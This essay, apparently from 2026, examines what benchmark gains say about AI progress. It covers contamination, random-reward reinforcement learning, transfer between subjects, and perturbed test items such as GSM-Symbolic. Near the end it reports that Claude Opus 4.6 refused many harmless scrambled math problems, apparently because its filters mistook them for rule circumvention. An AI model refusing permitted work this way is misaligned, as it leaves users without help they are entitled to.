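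The foundation's contest suggests how much special preparation can help. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes a system that scored 75.6% on the contest's public leaderboard. It uses an open model and runs on a single graphics processor without internet access. Frieder designed it for this kind of game but did not train it on the test games. It tries short sequences of moves to test its guesses about the rules, then saves the rules it has confirmed and those it has ruled out. ARC Prize lists another open model, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, at 5.8% without such preparation. The models, games and setups all differ, so the comparison is rough, but a system built for this kind of game can clearly score above 70% on games it has not seen.

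Special preparation doesn't always carry over, even to other games in the same benchmark. The foundation hired researchers to build setups around three public games, then tried these setups on the rest, with extreme results. With one setup, Claude Opus 4.6 went from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game but stayed at 0% on another.

Low scores on ARC-AGI-3 are also hard to interpret because the games require spatial perception as well as reasoning. *DiG-bench* (2026) describes text versions of five public games, which keep as much of the original logic as possible. Gemini 3.1 Pro, which scored 0.4% on the hidden games, cleared every level of all five text versions. These versions may be easier, since some of the original puzzles are spatial and would not translate exactly. Still, some of the models that failed in March could probably already work out unfamiliar rules when a game was presented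 as text.

The rise since then probably reflects more than a targeted fix. Models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all improved within a few months, and Astra passed the human average on SimpleBench, a very different test, in the same month as its ARC-AGI-3 result. In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, Marcus (2026) called the model impressive but considered it unknown how robustly it can model unfamiliar games. ARC Prize does not claim that the result amounts to general intelligence. The games in ARC-AGI-3 have fixed rules and a definite way to win, which many real problems lack.

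### Checking a hidden test

Hidden items lose their value once developers can train on them, but outsiders can't check items they can't see. OpenAI's engineers found the unfair tests in SWE-bench Verified because they could read its items. If a hidden benchmark has similar flaws, only the people who run it can notice them.

Private test items are also not completely secret, because evaluators usually have to send them to the developer's servers to test a commercial model. Zhang and colleagues thought developers were unlikely to train on this material, but kept some finished problems in reserve in case they did. The ARC Prize Foundation calls its 55 games for commercial models "semi-private" because they are exposed in the same way, and it guards the contest games more tightly.

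Zhang and colleagues promised to publish GSM1k by June 2025, so outsiders knew when they would be able to inspect the items, though the items would no longer be new after that. ARC Prize has instead set up an independent academic panel to audit its testing. This outside check is especially useful because five AI developers sponsor ARC-AGI-3. Sponsorship does not imply that the developers have seen the hidden games, but the public can't directly verify that they haven't.

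### Questions about the future

Forecasting tournaments don't need to keep their questions secret. The questions are about events that have not happened yet, so nobody can leak the answers. They also cover many subjects, so a forecaster has to find and weigh relevant information for each question.

Metaculus, a forecasting website, runs a series of such tournaments for AI systems. According to its *FutureEval*, developers enter forecasting bots, which combine one or more models with instructions and tools, and professional forecasters answer a subset of the same questions. In spring 2026, the professionals answered 99 of 297 questions. Typical questions asked how many vehicles Tesla would deliver in a quarter and whether OpenAI would file to go public by a certain date.

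The score depends on the probability that each side gave to what actually happened. For a yes-or-no question, the bots' score against the professionals is

100 × ln(bots' probability / professionals' probability)

If the bots give an event a 60% chance, the professionals give it 73%, and it happens, the bots score about −20. A score of zero means that the two sides did equally well. Both sides answer the same questions, so the professionals serve as a control for how hard a season's questions are. Metaculus needs this control because it cannot test a new bot on last year's questions, whose answers are now public.

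*FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) compared a team of ten professionals with a team of the ten best bots. The bots averaged −0.26 per question against the professionals. Their earlier scores were −11.3 and −8.9 in the third and fourth quarters of 2024, −17.7 and −20.03 in the first two quarters of 2025, and −1.25 in spring 2026. The gap was widest in the second quarter of 2025, and most of the improvement came between then and spring 2026.

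The summer gap of 0.26 points is less precise than it looks. Wilson reports a p-value of 0.935, so a gap at least this large would be very likely even between equally good teams. The p-value implies a standard error of about 3.2 points, which makes the data compatible with a lead of about 6 points for either side. The change since spring could also be chance, but the fall from 20 points is much too large to be chance if the amount of noise was the same.

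The choice of bots makes a large difference. A team of all 274 bots scored −12.08. Four of the ten professionals also beat every individual bot. It is fair to conclude that a team of the best bots now forecasts about as well as a team of professionals.

This is good evidence against memorization, but it does not show how much the underlying models improved. Bot developers can raise their scores without a better model by studying mistakes on past questions, changing the instructions and averaging several forecasts. To separate these effects, Metaculus also runs major models with a fixed prompt and tracks their scores over time. Gains in these scores cannot come from better instructions, although model developers could still have trained the models on forecasting.

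Forecasters can also do well by copying other people's judgment. The benchmark ForecastBench compares models with superforecasters, people with an exceptional forecasting record. Its organizers announced in July 2026 that models had probably caught up (Forecasting Research Institute, *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*). Some of the questions come from prediction markets, and the forecasters receive the current market price. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) corrected for the number of forecasters tested and found that none reliably beat that price, including the superforecasters' median forecast. On these questions, a model could match the superforecasters by repeating the price. Questions without a market price avoid this problem, unless the model can find someone else's forecast online.

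## Experiments that control what a model was trained on

New questions can show how far an improvement extends, but they rarely show what caused it. The most direct way to find the cause is to train two copies of the same model on different material and give both the same tests. Because the copies started out identical, any difference in their scores comes from the training or from chance.

The researchers also know what they left out of the training. If a copy trained only on mathematics also gets better at programming, the improvement has carried over to a subject the training did not cover.

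### Giving every model the same preparation

Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt asked in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence* (2025) why newer models score higher than older ones. They suspected that developers had increasingly trained on the test task, for example by adding question-and-answer examples to pre-training or choosing training data by its effect on benchmark scores. Unlike contamination, this does not require training on any test items. They consider training on the test task acceptable, or at least unavoidable.

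They tested 56 open models from 2024 and earlier on GSM8K and on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions about many subjects. Models that use more computing power in pre-training usually score higher, so they fitted an equation that takes this into account:

accuracy = *r* + *α* · max(0, log *C* − *c*) + *θN*

Here *r* is the score from guessing, *C* is the computing power used in pre-training, and *c* is the point beyond which scores start to rise. *N* is 1 for models trained after November 2023 and 0 for older ones, so *θ* is the newer models' average lead over older models trained with the same computing power. The lead was 7 points on MMLU and 19 on GSM8K.

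Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues then fine-tuned all 56 models on the same material, using about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from other benchmarks for MMLU and about 600,000 mathematics examples for GSM8K. The older models improved much more than the newer ones, whose lead shrank to half a point on each test and was no longer statistically significant. Models with more pre-training still did better, so the fine-tuning had not simply brought every model to the same level.

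The researchers also created such a lead on purpose by fine-tuning copies of the older models, which then beat the originals by 8.6 points on MMLU and 22.3 on GSM8K. Fine-tuning both groups further on the same material reduced the gap to 0.6 points on each test.

On MMLU, the newer models' advantage was mostly skill at answering multiple-choice questions. Two other benchmarks, ARC and HellaSwag, are normally scored by checking which answer the model gives the highest probability as a continuation of the question, without showing it a list of options. Newer and older models did about equally well under this method. When Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues listed the options as MMLU does, the newer models led by 12.0 and 11.4 points. Removing the list from MMLU cut their lead there to 0.8 points. If the newer models had memorized the MMLU questions, they should have kept more of their lead without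 the list.

The GSM8K result is harder to interpret. Hundreds of thousands of mathematics examples can teach more than a test format, and the older models may have learned the same mathematics from them that newer models had learned in pre-training. In that case the newer models' lead was real, but relatively little extra training could reproduce it. Nearly all of the gain from Llama 2 to Llama 3 carried over to the new problems in GSM1k, which supports this reading. Comparing models by pre-training compute also leaves out a practical advantage of the newer models. Llama 3 8B closely matched Llama 2 70B, which took a similar amount of computing power to train but needs far more to run.

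Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues compare the situation to the 1968 Olympics in Mexico City, where runners who had trained at high altitude were better prepared. The organizers did not ban altitude training, and other athletes took it up. Giving all models the same preparation would likewise let evaluators compare them without first finding out how each developer had prepared its own.

More recent data show a lasting rise mainly in mathematics. In *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) estimated the score that only the top 2% of open models exceed at each level of pre-training. On four of six benchmarks, an estimate from one period still held in the next, but on difficult mathematics problems the newer models kept exceeding it. Because the models weren't given equal preparation, we can't tell how much of that rise came from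 more practice on similar problems. They also checked whether contamination had raised frontier models' scores on the 2025 AIME, a school mathematics competition, and found no clear evidence that it had.

The choice of preparation can distort the comparison. In *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks*, Wang and Heckel (2026) fine-tuned one small model separately on 1,000 examples from each of four datasets. Its accuracy on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, varied by more than 16 points depending on the dataset. Their alternative needs only the benchmark and one correct answer. They first use reinforcement learning to train the model on a single solved question, then train it on the other questions without their answers, rewarding whichever answer it gives most often.

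In published results, versions of Qwen2.5-Math-7B fine-tuned for reasoning also led the original, an open mathematics model from the Chinese company Alibaba, by an average of 27 points. After all of them, including the original, received this preparation, the original roughly matched most of the fine-tuned versions. The preparation raised a small Llama model's score on MATH-500 from 0.6% to 40.5%, so its first score barely reflected its mathematical ability. Models fine-tuned on solutions by DeepSeek-R1, a much stronger model, kept an advantage, which suggests that they had learned something the originals could not pick up from practice alone.

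Unequal preparation may also explain why benchmarks often rank models differently. Zhang (2026) reports an average Kendall's τ of 0.52 between the rankings of 61 models on 24 benchmarks. Ignoring ties, this means that two benchmarks put a random pair of models in the same order about 76% of the time. Wang and Heckel's preparation raised the correlation between rankings on two mathematics benchmarks from 0.58 to 0.91. If the rankings had differed because of differences in mathematical ability, a little practice should not have brought them so much closer together.

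### Completing a question from its opening words

Qwen2.5-Math had probably been trained on many of the test questions, which complicates its results. In *Reasoning or Memorization?*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) gave models only the beginning of each question and let them continue. One MATH-500 question asks for how many integers *n* greater than 1 the number 2²⁴ is a perfect *n*th power. The related model Qwen2.5-7B, given an opening that did not include 2²⁴, reproduced the rest of the question and gave the correct answer, 7. Llama 3.1 8B continued with a different question.

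The table shows how often the models reproduced the rest of a question exactly from its first 60%.

| Benchmark | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 54.6% | 3.8% |
| AIME 2024 | 20.0% | 0% |
| AIME 2025 | 0% | 0% |
| LiveMathBench, May 2025 version | 0% | 0% |
| MinervaMath | 0.4% | 0% |

Qwen2.5-Math-7B also gave the right answer to 53.6% of the incomplete MATH-500 questions, compared with 2% on LiveMathBench. Skill at mathematics can't explain this, since even an excellent mathematician could not work out the missing words. The comparison with newer tests rules out the possibility that competition questions are easy to guess. The low figure for MinervaMath, an older benchmark, shows that publication alone does not guarantee memorization.

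A model that can recite a question may also be able to solve it, so 54.6% is not the share of the score that came from memory. The method can also miss questions that the model trained on only as paraphrases, because the model may be unable to recite the originals.

### How random rewards can raise a score

Contamination became central to a dispute about reinforcement learning. In the usual method for mathematics, the model writes several solutions to a problem and a program rewards correct final answers. Training then makes solutions with above-average rewards more likely. In 2025, Rulin Shao and colleagues made the rewards random. As *Checking the Checkers* (2026) recounts, this raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's accuracy on MATH-500 by 21.4 points, while correct rewards raised it by 29.1. The random rewards contained no information about mathematics, so the model must already have been able to produce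 most of the extra correct answers. Llama and OLMo 2 models improved little or got worse, and Qwen's gains largely disappeared on AIME 2025.

Wu and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored much lower when a question appeared inside standard chat markers than when it appeared as plain text. Much of the apparent gain from training only brought the model back to the score it could already get on plain-text questions.

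The training algorithm can also favor answers that the model was already likely to give. Random rewards should push the probability of each piece of text up as often as down, and these pushes should cancel out if the algorithm applies them all equally. However, the algorithm ignores some pushes once a probability has moved too far in one round. With a limit of 20%, a piece of text that starts with a probability of 0.5 has a range of 0.4 to 0.6. Outside this range, the algorithm ignores pushes that would move the probability further away but still applies those that bring it back. If the starting probability is 0.85, the range is 0.68 to 1.02. Since no probability can exceed 1, this one can leave the range only at the bottom, where the algorithm applies only upward pushes. This biases training toward text that was already very likely, which on MATH-500 could include memorized solutions.

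To test this explanation, Wu and colleagues needed problems that the model could not have memorized. They wrote a program that generates arithmetic expressions with up to 20 steps from whole numbers, fractions, squares and cubes. The model rarely gets every decimal right, so they gave partial credit for an answer *a* when the correct answer is *b*:

reward = 1 − 0.5 · min(|*a* − *b*|, 1) − 0.5 · min(|*a* − *b*| / |*b*|, 1)

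Researchers trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on 700 problems with a given number of steps and tested it on another 300. An answer of 100.5 instead of 100 earned a reward of about 0.75. With correct rewards, the model improved steadily and eventually did better than the best of 16 attempts by the original model. Random rewards brought only small, unstable gains on five-step problems, and these mostly disappeared on ten-step problems. Rewarding wrong answers and penalizing right ones quickly destroyed the model's performance.

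Wu and colleagues conclude that contamination, not Qwen's strength in mathematics, explains the gains from random rewards. Their experiment does not fully establish this, because long arithmetic problems differ from competition problems in other ways besides being new. A model might have learned useful methods for competition problems that random rewards can strengthen, but no comparable methods for ten-step arithmetic. AIME 2025 is a closer comparison because it is new and a real competition, but its problems are much harder than most in MATH-500.

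Other researchers have defended explanations that do not depend on leaked questions. Shao and colleagues pointed to Qwen's habit of writing out solutions as computer code. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) argues that its training data does not overlap with Qwen's, although this does not address the worry about leaked test questions. *Checking the Checkers* also cites gains from random rewards in models outside the Qwen family, and describes the dispute as unresolved. In *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026), researchers gave a version of OLMo 2 random rewards for its responses to meaningless strings of text. The effect of the training depended on whether the strings came with an instruction to solve a math problem. Since the strings contained no questions, memorized answers to them can't explain the difference.

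In all of these explanations, the gain comes from abilities the model already had. So when developers report only a higher MATH-500 score for a new training method, readers can't tell whether the method taught the model any mathematics. Readers would also need results from a copy of the model trained with random rewards, or from a test newer than the model.

### What mathematics training does for other subjects

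In *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, Huan, Li and colleagues (2025) trained copies of Qwen3-14B-Base on the same mathematics problems in two ways. Supervised fine-tuning trained a copy to imitate correct solutions written by a larger model. Reinforcement learning rewarded a copy for reaching correct answers in solutions it wrote itself. The table gives average scores on four benchmarks of each type. "Other reasoning" covers science, programming, planning and medicine, and "non-reasoning" includes following instructions and answering questions about a conversation.

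| Type of test | Before training | Supervised fine-tuning | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 27.7 | 49.8 | 53.8 |
| Other reasoning | 30.2 | 45.3 | 51.0 |
| Non-reasoning | 45.7 | 21.1 | 53.2 |

(Huan and colleagues print 60.0 for reinforcement learning on other reasoning, but their four scores average 51.0.)

Most of the gain that both copies showed on other reasoning comes from one planning benchmark, on which the original model scored 10.7% and both copies scored above 65%. Without that benchmark, the average rose by only about 1 point with supervised fine-tuning, but by nearly 10 with reinforcement learning. The clearest difference was in programming, where the score fell from 29.7% to 21.9% with supervised fine-tuning and rose to 40.6% with reinforcement learning.

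The supervised copy may have done worse on non-reasoning tasks without forgetting what it knew. It scored 2.3% on HaluEval, which asks whether a text contains made-up information. Guessing would get about half of these questions right, so the copy probably failed to answer in the expected form. Equal preparation could show how much of the loss came from such failures. Either way, the copy would have been less useful to someone who used it as it was.

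Huan and colleagues also examined more than 20 existing models and summarized how well each one's progress carried over in an index:

transferability = 100 × (average relative gain on other tasks) / (average relative gain in mathematics)

Models trained by reinforcement learning consistently had higher index values than those trained by supervised fine-tuning. However, the index can mislead because a small gain in mathematics makes it large, so the separate scores are more informative. Another supervised copy, trained on shorter solutions, had an index value of 741.5 for other reasoning because its mathematics had barely improved. Its average score on other reasoning was no higher than the first supervised copy's.

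In a smaller experiment, Bernier, Ghamizi and colleagues (2026) found a similar difference between the two methods when they trained models to plan the operation of a power grid (*Can Large Language Models Reason and Optimize Under Constraints?*). Supervised fine-tuning improved the format of the answers but not how many physical constraints they satisfied. Reinforcement learning led to modest improvements on some grids.

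Transfer also varied by subject in *When Domains Interact* (2026). Qwen3-4B-Base gained about 20 points on MATH-500 whichever subject it was trained on. Science improved somewhat after training on other subjects, but logic and puzzles hardly improved without direct training. The math gain may reflect what the model could already do, since random rewards raised an older Qwen model's score on the same benchmark by about as much, and Wu and colleagues found similar signs of memorization in Qwen3. The puzzle results are better evidence about transfer, and they suggest there was little.

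*Where and What to Reward?* (2026) reports a similar asymmetry. Reinforcement learning on ordinary chat requests, with another model scoring the responses, improved mathematics and programming nearly as much as practice on mathematics problems with checked answers. Gains on open-ended tasks depended much more on the kind of training. They required a model to score the responses and grew as the practice requests became more open-ended. A higher mathematics score is therefore weak evidence that a model has become better at writing or giving advice.

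The best-controlled transfer experiment of 2026 measured how much training on a realistic amount of material similar to some benchmark items raises scores on the rest. Spiesberger and colleagues estimated that each item in the MBPP programming benchmark has about 4 near-duplicates in every 10,000 training examples. They reproduced this rate with the MuSR benchmark of reasoning about short stories. They trained one copy of each model on 10,000 ordinary examples. For another copy, they replaced 500 of those examples with reworded versions of half the MuSR items, four for each item.

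On the unused half of MuSR, the second copy scored higher than the first by 11.4 points for Olmo 3, 9.9 for Qwen3-8B and 11.4 for Qwen3.5-9B. Pre-training data can't explain the Qwen differences, because both copies of each model had the same pre-training. Part of the Olmo difference arose because the copy trained with ordinary examples got worse late in training. Still, changing 5% of the fine-tuning data made each model look about 10 points better on items it had never practiced. Training on material that resembled the MuSR items but didn't pose the same problems had almost no effect.

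### Whether the results apply to frontier models

Nearly all of these experiments used open models with at most 14 billion parameters, the numbers a neural network learns in training. The largest model in the equal-preparation study had only 70 billion. Frontier developers train larger models on far more varied material and combine many rounds of fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. A gain that stays narrow after a few hours of training on one dataset might spread further with that training. But Spiesberger and colleagues point out that a larger training set probably contains more near-duplicates of test items.

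The small-model results show that familiarity alone can raise a score on a mathematics benchmark by 20 points. The effect may differ in size for larger models, and the results do not show that it explains the progress of frontier models, which have also improved on unseen games and on questions about future events.

Outsiders can't settle the question by repeating these experiments on commercial models. *Position* (Zhang, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) notes that third parties can't measure how much a model's training data overlaps with the tests without access to that data. Preparing every model equally also requires permission to fine-tune each one. The completion test is easier to apply because it needs only a model's output, and OpenAI used a similar approach on SWE-bench Verified. But a commercial model may have learned not to recite its training data, so its failure to complete a question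 is weak evidence that it hasn't seen that question.

Developers could do the experiment themselves by choosing a type of task before training a new model, training two copies, one without examples of that task, and reporting how both perform on it. Running all of training twice for a full-size model would be very expensive, but they could limit the experiment to the last stages, where they do most of the deliberate preparation for particular tasks.

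## The same problem with new numbers, new wording or irrelevant facts

Outsiders who can't control what a commercial model trains on can still change the questions they ask it. A perturbation is a controlled change to an item, such as new numbers, new wording or an added sentence. If the change leaves the method of solution the same, a model that solved the original by working through it should solve the new version too.

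Barker, Lakha and colleagues (2026), in *Testing LLM Arithmetic Reasoning Generalization with Automatic Numeric-Remapping Attacks*, illustrate this with a problem from GSM8K. Natalia sells 48 clips in April and half as many in May, and the model has to work out the total. To turn the problem into a template, we replace the numbers with variables. If Natalia sells *n* clips in April and divides that number by *d* to get her sales in May, the total is

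*n* + *n*/*d*

In the original, *n* is 48 and *d* is 2, so the answer is 72. If *n* is 30 and *d* is 5, the answer is 36. The template must also require *n* to be divisible by *d*, because Natalia can't sell part of a clip. A program can then generate many variants and calculate the right answer to each.

We can also add a distractor, information that should not change the answer. Suppose ten of the clips Natalia sold in April were blue. She still sold 36 in total, and a model that answers 26 has subtracted the blue clips even though their color doesn't affect the total.

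Changing a problem's numbers makes a memorized answer useless, but a model that has memorized the method for that kind of problem can still pass. Adding an irrelevant fact makes the problem harder for such a model, because it has to select the facts the method applies to. Changing only the wording is a weaker check for memorization than changing the numbers, because the answer stays the same and a model that recognizes the problem can still give the memorized answer.

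### GSM-Symbolic

Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) at Apple ran the best-known study of this kind, *GSM-Symbolic*. They made templates from 100 GSM8K questions and generated 50 variants of each. They reviewed ten variants per template by hand, and rechecked any question that fewer than two models had solved. They tested 25 models, most of them small open ones. In a separate test, they added an irrelevant fact to each question. The table gives the scores of five models.

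| Model | 100 original questions | Variants | Variants with a distractor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-mini | 85.0% | 80.7% | 18.0% |
| Gemma 2 9B (instruction-tuned) | 87.0% | 79.1% | 22.3% |
| GPT-4o | 95.0% | 94.9% | 63.1% |
| o1-mini | 93.0% | 94.5% | 66.0% |
| o1-preview | 96.0% | 92.7% | 77.4% |

Most models did somewhat worse on the variants than on the originals. Changing only the names made less difference than changing the numbers. Mirzadeh and colleagues suggested contamination as one explanation. But GPT-4o's score hardly changed, so there is no sign that this model relied on memorized answers.

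The distractors had a much larger effect. In one question, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's kiwis are smaller than average. The correct total is 190, but both o1-mini and Llama 3 8B subtracted the five small ones and answered 185. In another question, o1-preview had to add up the cost of some school supplies at current prices. The question mentioned that prices had been 10% lower the year before, and the model took 10% off.

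Worked examples did not solve the problem. Mirzadeh and colleagues put eight solved variants of the same question, without distractors, in the prompt, so the model only had to repeat the method with new numbers. Llama 3 8B did about as badly as before, and it did no better with eight solved examples that each contained a distractor to ignore. Some weaker models, however, improved a lot with the solved variants.

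Mirzadeh and colleagues concluded that the language models of the time were not capable of genuine logical reasoning. They hypothesized that the models instead imitated reasoning steps from their training data. A model trained on many problems in which someone gives away or loses a few items may learn to subtract whenever a small number appears late in a problem.

This conclusion goes further than the results. The models solved most of the problems without distractors, and GPT-4o did so even with new numbers. Ignoring irrelevant facts is only one part of reasoning, so a model can be bad at it and still be able to reason. The distractors also lowered some models' scores much more than others. GPT-4o's score fell by 31.8 points, while the score of o1-preview, an early reasoning model, fell by 15.3.

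A small fine-tuning experiment gives more direct evidence about targeted fixes. Mirzadeh and colleagues trained Phi-3.5-mini on 10,000 variants of problems with one extra condition, built from templates that were not in the test. The model got slightly better at new problems with one extra condition but worse at problems with two.

### Why 5,000 variants are not 5,000 separate questions

The statistical evidence for a drop on the variants is weaker than it first appears. Mirzadeh and colleagues treated the variants as 50 tests of 100 questions each and compared the 50 scores with the score on the originals. Gemma 2 27B scored 92% on the originals and averaged 88.3% on the variants. The 50 scores had a standard deviation of 2.56 points, so their average has a standard error of 2.56/√50, or about 0.36 points. The drop of 3.7 points looks very large by comparison.

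However, this comparison treats the 92% as exact, when it comes from a single attempt at 100 questions. The formula for independent items gives it a standard error of about 2.7 points. Once we include this uncertainty, the drop is less than one and a half times its standard error and could easily be chance.

Desi Ivanova and two colleagues raised this objection in *Towards more rigorous evaluations of language models* (ICLR Blogposts, 2025). Mirzadeh and colleagues replied that they accept their results are not significant under Ivanova's assumptions, but disagree with those assumptions. In their view, anyone who really understands a grade-school problem will solve every version of it, so there should be almost no random variation to allow for. Gemma 2 9B sometimes solved an original question and then failed a version with only the names changed.

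They are right that a model that passes some versions of a simple problem and fails others has not mastered it. But this does not establish that models do worse on new versions than on the originals, which would suggest memorization, because an unreliable model could be equally unreliable on both.

A further difficulty is that variants of the same template are not independent, much like questions about the same passage in the DROP reading test. A model that misunderstands "half as many" will probably fail nearly every variant of the clips problem. Suppose there are *N* answers in total, *m* variants per template, and a correlation of *ρ* between answers to variants of the same template. The answers then contain about as much information as this number of independent ones:

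*N* / (1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*)

With 5,000 answers, 50 variants per template and a correlation of 0.5 (an invented figure), the result is 196.

Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, repeated the test on 20 of the open models and analyzed the answers with a mixed model. This is a regression that allows some templates to be harder than others:

log( *p* / (1 − *p*) ) = *a* + *bV* + *u*

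Here *p* is the probability of a right answer, and *V* is 0 for an original question and 1 for a variant. Each template has its own value of *u*, which is high if the template is easy for the model. *b* measures how much changing an original to a variant affects the model's chances on the same template. To estimate the uncertainty, Długosz and colleagues drew 2,000 random samples of 100 templates, with repeats allowed within each sample, and refitted the regression to each one, always keeping all the versions of a template together.

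The change was statistically significant for 8 of the 20 models. In 20 tests at the usual threshold, about one will come out significant by chance even if nothing has changed. After correction for this, only Phi-2's drop from 60.0% to 39.7% was still significant.

The other 19 models may still have been affected. Nineteen of the 20 scores fell, and the average drop across all the models was 5.3 points, but with only 100 original questions the test could barely detect a drop of 7 points. The 19 lower scores also aren't 19 separate pieces of evidence, because every model answered the same original questions. If those questions happened to be a little easier than their variants, nearly all the scores would fall.

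Długosz and colleagues found that the variants contained larger numbers, which is one reason the originals may have been easier. To measure this, they added up the base-10 logarithms of the whole numbers in each question, so each extra digit adds about 1 to the total. When they included this total in the regression, the drop remained significant for only four of the eight models.

Mirzadeh and colleagues had considered the size of the numbers but thought the difference too small to matter. In Gemma 2 9B's solutions, 98.9% of the calculations were correct on GSM8K and 98.3% on the variants. But if a solution has four calculations and any mistake makes the answer wrong, this gap alone would lower the score by about 2.3 points.

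The eight models also failed for different reasons. Phi-2's drop disappeared when Długosz and colleagues asked it for Python code and ran the code. It could apparently work out what to calculate but made arithmetic mistakes. Gemma 2 9B and Mathstral, a mathematics model from Mistral, did worse on the variants only with the original prompt format, and larger numbers did not explain their drop. Długosz and colleagues could find no explanation for it other than patterns learned from training data.

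The rerun also casts doubt on the largest drop in the original results. Mirzadeh and colleagues reported a fall from 50% to 25.6% for Gemma 7B, but Długosz and colleagues measured 48.0% and 47.7%. The original table gives Gemma 7B the same average and standard deviation on the variants as its instruction-tuned version, so one entry is probably a copying error.

### New numbers with newer models

Długosz and colleagues tested no frontier models and no models released after 2024. Barker and colleagues tested three more recent open models on GSM8K problems with new numbers. GPT-OSS 120B, an open model from OpenAI, turned each question into a formula and chose the new numbers, and a program then calculated the answer. GPT-OSS solved 87.8% of the 732 variants that passed their checks, DeepSeek-R1 70B solved 80.6%, and Gemma 4 31B solved 74.2%. All three scored above 96% on variants from two other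 benchmarks, whose problems are shorter and more uniform.

Barker and colleagues report these scores as drops of 12.2, 19.4 and 25.8 points from 100%, because they made variants only of questions that GPT-OSS had answered correctly. That baseline is too high for the other two models. Gemma 4 solved 1,627 of the 2,000 original questions, so it solved at most 86% of the 1,885 that GPT-OSS got right.

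Even for GPT-OSS, part of the drop may be luck, because this test starts with questions the model had already answered correctly. Scott Alexander's GPT-3 retest was biased in the opposite direction, toward improvement, because he repeated only failures. Barker and colleagues could have measured this bias by asking the original questions again.

They also checked the variants mainly by automatic means, which can miss mistakes in the wording, such as a number that appears twice in a story but is changed only once. They rejected more than 60% of the possible GSM8K variants to avoid such errors, but some may remain.

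### Were the distractors really irrelevant?

GPT-4o's drop of nearly 32 points on the distractor test is too large for the statistical objections to explain. Critics have instead questioned the distractors. People usually mention a fact because it matters, so a model may have good reason to use it. One question from the original test asks how much more ten loaves of bread cost than ten muffins, "if we plan to donate" some of each. The expected answer ignores the donation, but the models compared the cost of what would be left, which is a reasonable reading of the question.

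A 2026 replication tested this objection with GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5. Because Apple had not released its distractor questions, Claude Opus 4.6 wrote new ones, of which 945 were usable. Scores again fell by about as much as in the original test. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 then judged whether each added fact was truly irrelevant. GPT-5.5 accepted only 117 of the 945 questions. On those 117, scores fell by between 0 and 2 points, and none of the drops was statistically distinguishable from zero.

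The accepted distractors included a bulk discount that the order was too small to qualify for, and days off taken in a month the question was not about. The rejected ones included a statement that three of a basketball player's shots had later been reclassified as two-pointers, which GPT-5.5 was right to reject because it could change his total score.

Other rejections are harder to defend. One question gave an item's current price and mentioned that it had cost less in a sale the month before. GPT-5.5 rejected the question as ambiguous, although a shopper who wants to know today's cost has no reason to use last month's price. o1-preview made almost the same mistake with the school supplies question, which GPT-5.5 might also have rejected if it had judged Apple's questions.

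This points to a more general problem with the filtering. The distractors that look most relevant are the hardest to ignore, but they are also the most likely to be ambiguous. A model that tends to treat irrelevant facts as important may label these distractors ambiguous when it acts as a judge, and so remove the questions it would get wrong. The remaining questions would be clear, but too easy to test for this weakness.

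The two judges also disagreed often. Claude Opus 4.6 accepted 36% of the distractors and GPT-5.5 accepted 12%. Their agreement was 0.32, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Even so, the drop was indistinguishable from zero with either judge's selection. With 117 questions, the replication could have missed a drop of a few points, but not one of 30 points.

The replication gives good reason to think that ambiguity caused much of the original drop, but we can't tell how much without Apple's questions. Neither study reports how people did on the questions with distractors. A better test would also ask people to solve them. If nearly everyone gives the same answer, the question is clear enough, and we can count a different answer from a model as a mistake.

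If a newer model ignores the donation in the bread question and gives the expected answer, it may have become better at identifying relevant facts, or it may have learned that test questions often contain facts to ignore. A model that applied that pattern too broadly would also ignore details that a user had mentioned for good reason.

### Competition problems in scrambled text

Perturbations of harder problems show a large gap between frontier models and smaller open ones. In *Robust Reasoning Benchmark*, Golikov, Opryshko and colleagues (2026) changed the text of problems from the 2024 and 2025 AIME competitions in 13 ways, but kept the mathematics and the answers the same. For example, they reversed the letters of each word, alternated the words of two different problems, or wrote the text down the first column of a grid, up the second and so on. The prompts explained how to recover the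 original text wherever this was not obvious.

GPT-5.4 lost an average of 3% across the 13 changes, and Gemini 3.1 Pro lost 8%. Nemotron-7B, a small open model from Nvidia, lost 53%, and a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model lost 47%. Claude Opus 4.6 lost 52%, but mainly because it refused to answer, so its average doesn't show how well it can reason about these problems. Golikov and colleagues suspect that its safety filters misclassified the scrambled text as an attempt to get around its rules.

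The other low scores need careful interpretation. Golikov and colleagues describe the difficulty as constant because a person with pen and paper could recover every problem. But for a model, recovering the text is an extra task that uses part of its limit of about 32,000 tokens, and they counted any answer that reached the limit as wrong. Splitting words into letters also raises the same tokenization problem as the strawberry question. Qwen3's score of 0% when the letters of two problems alternated may therefore reflect its ability to read letters more than its mathematical ability.

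Even the strongest models' scores depended heavily on the type of change. On the 2024 problems, Gemini scored 99% when the text ran back and forth along the rows of a grid, but 65% when it ran up and down the columns. Qwen3 scored 16% and about 1%, respectively. All the models scored fairly well when the changes left the words readable, such as extra double negatives or new names for ordinary terms. These changes are closer to a test of reasoning, because the model has to keep track of meanings but doesn't have to decode any letters.

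To study reasoning without the decoding step, Golikov and colleagues gave the models several ordinary problems in one prompt and scored only the last. All the open models, from 7 to 120 billion parameters, did worse on that problem than when they were given it alone. The researchers attribute this to interference from the model's own earlier work. In the models they examined internally, part of the attention went to the earlier, unrelated problems while the model solved the last one.

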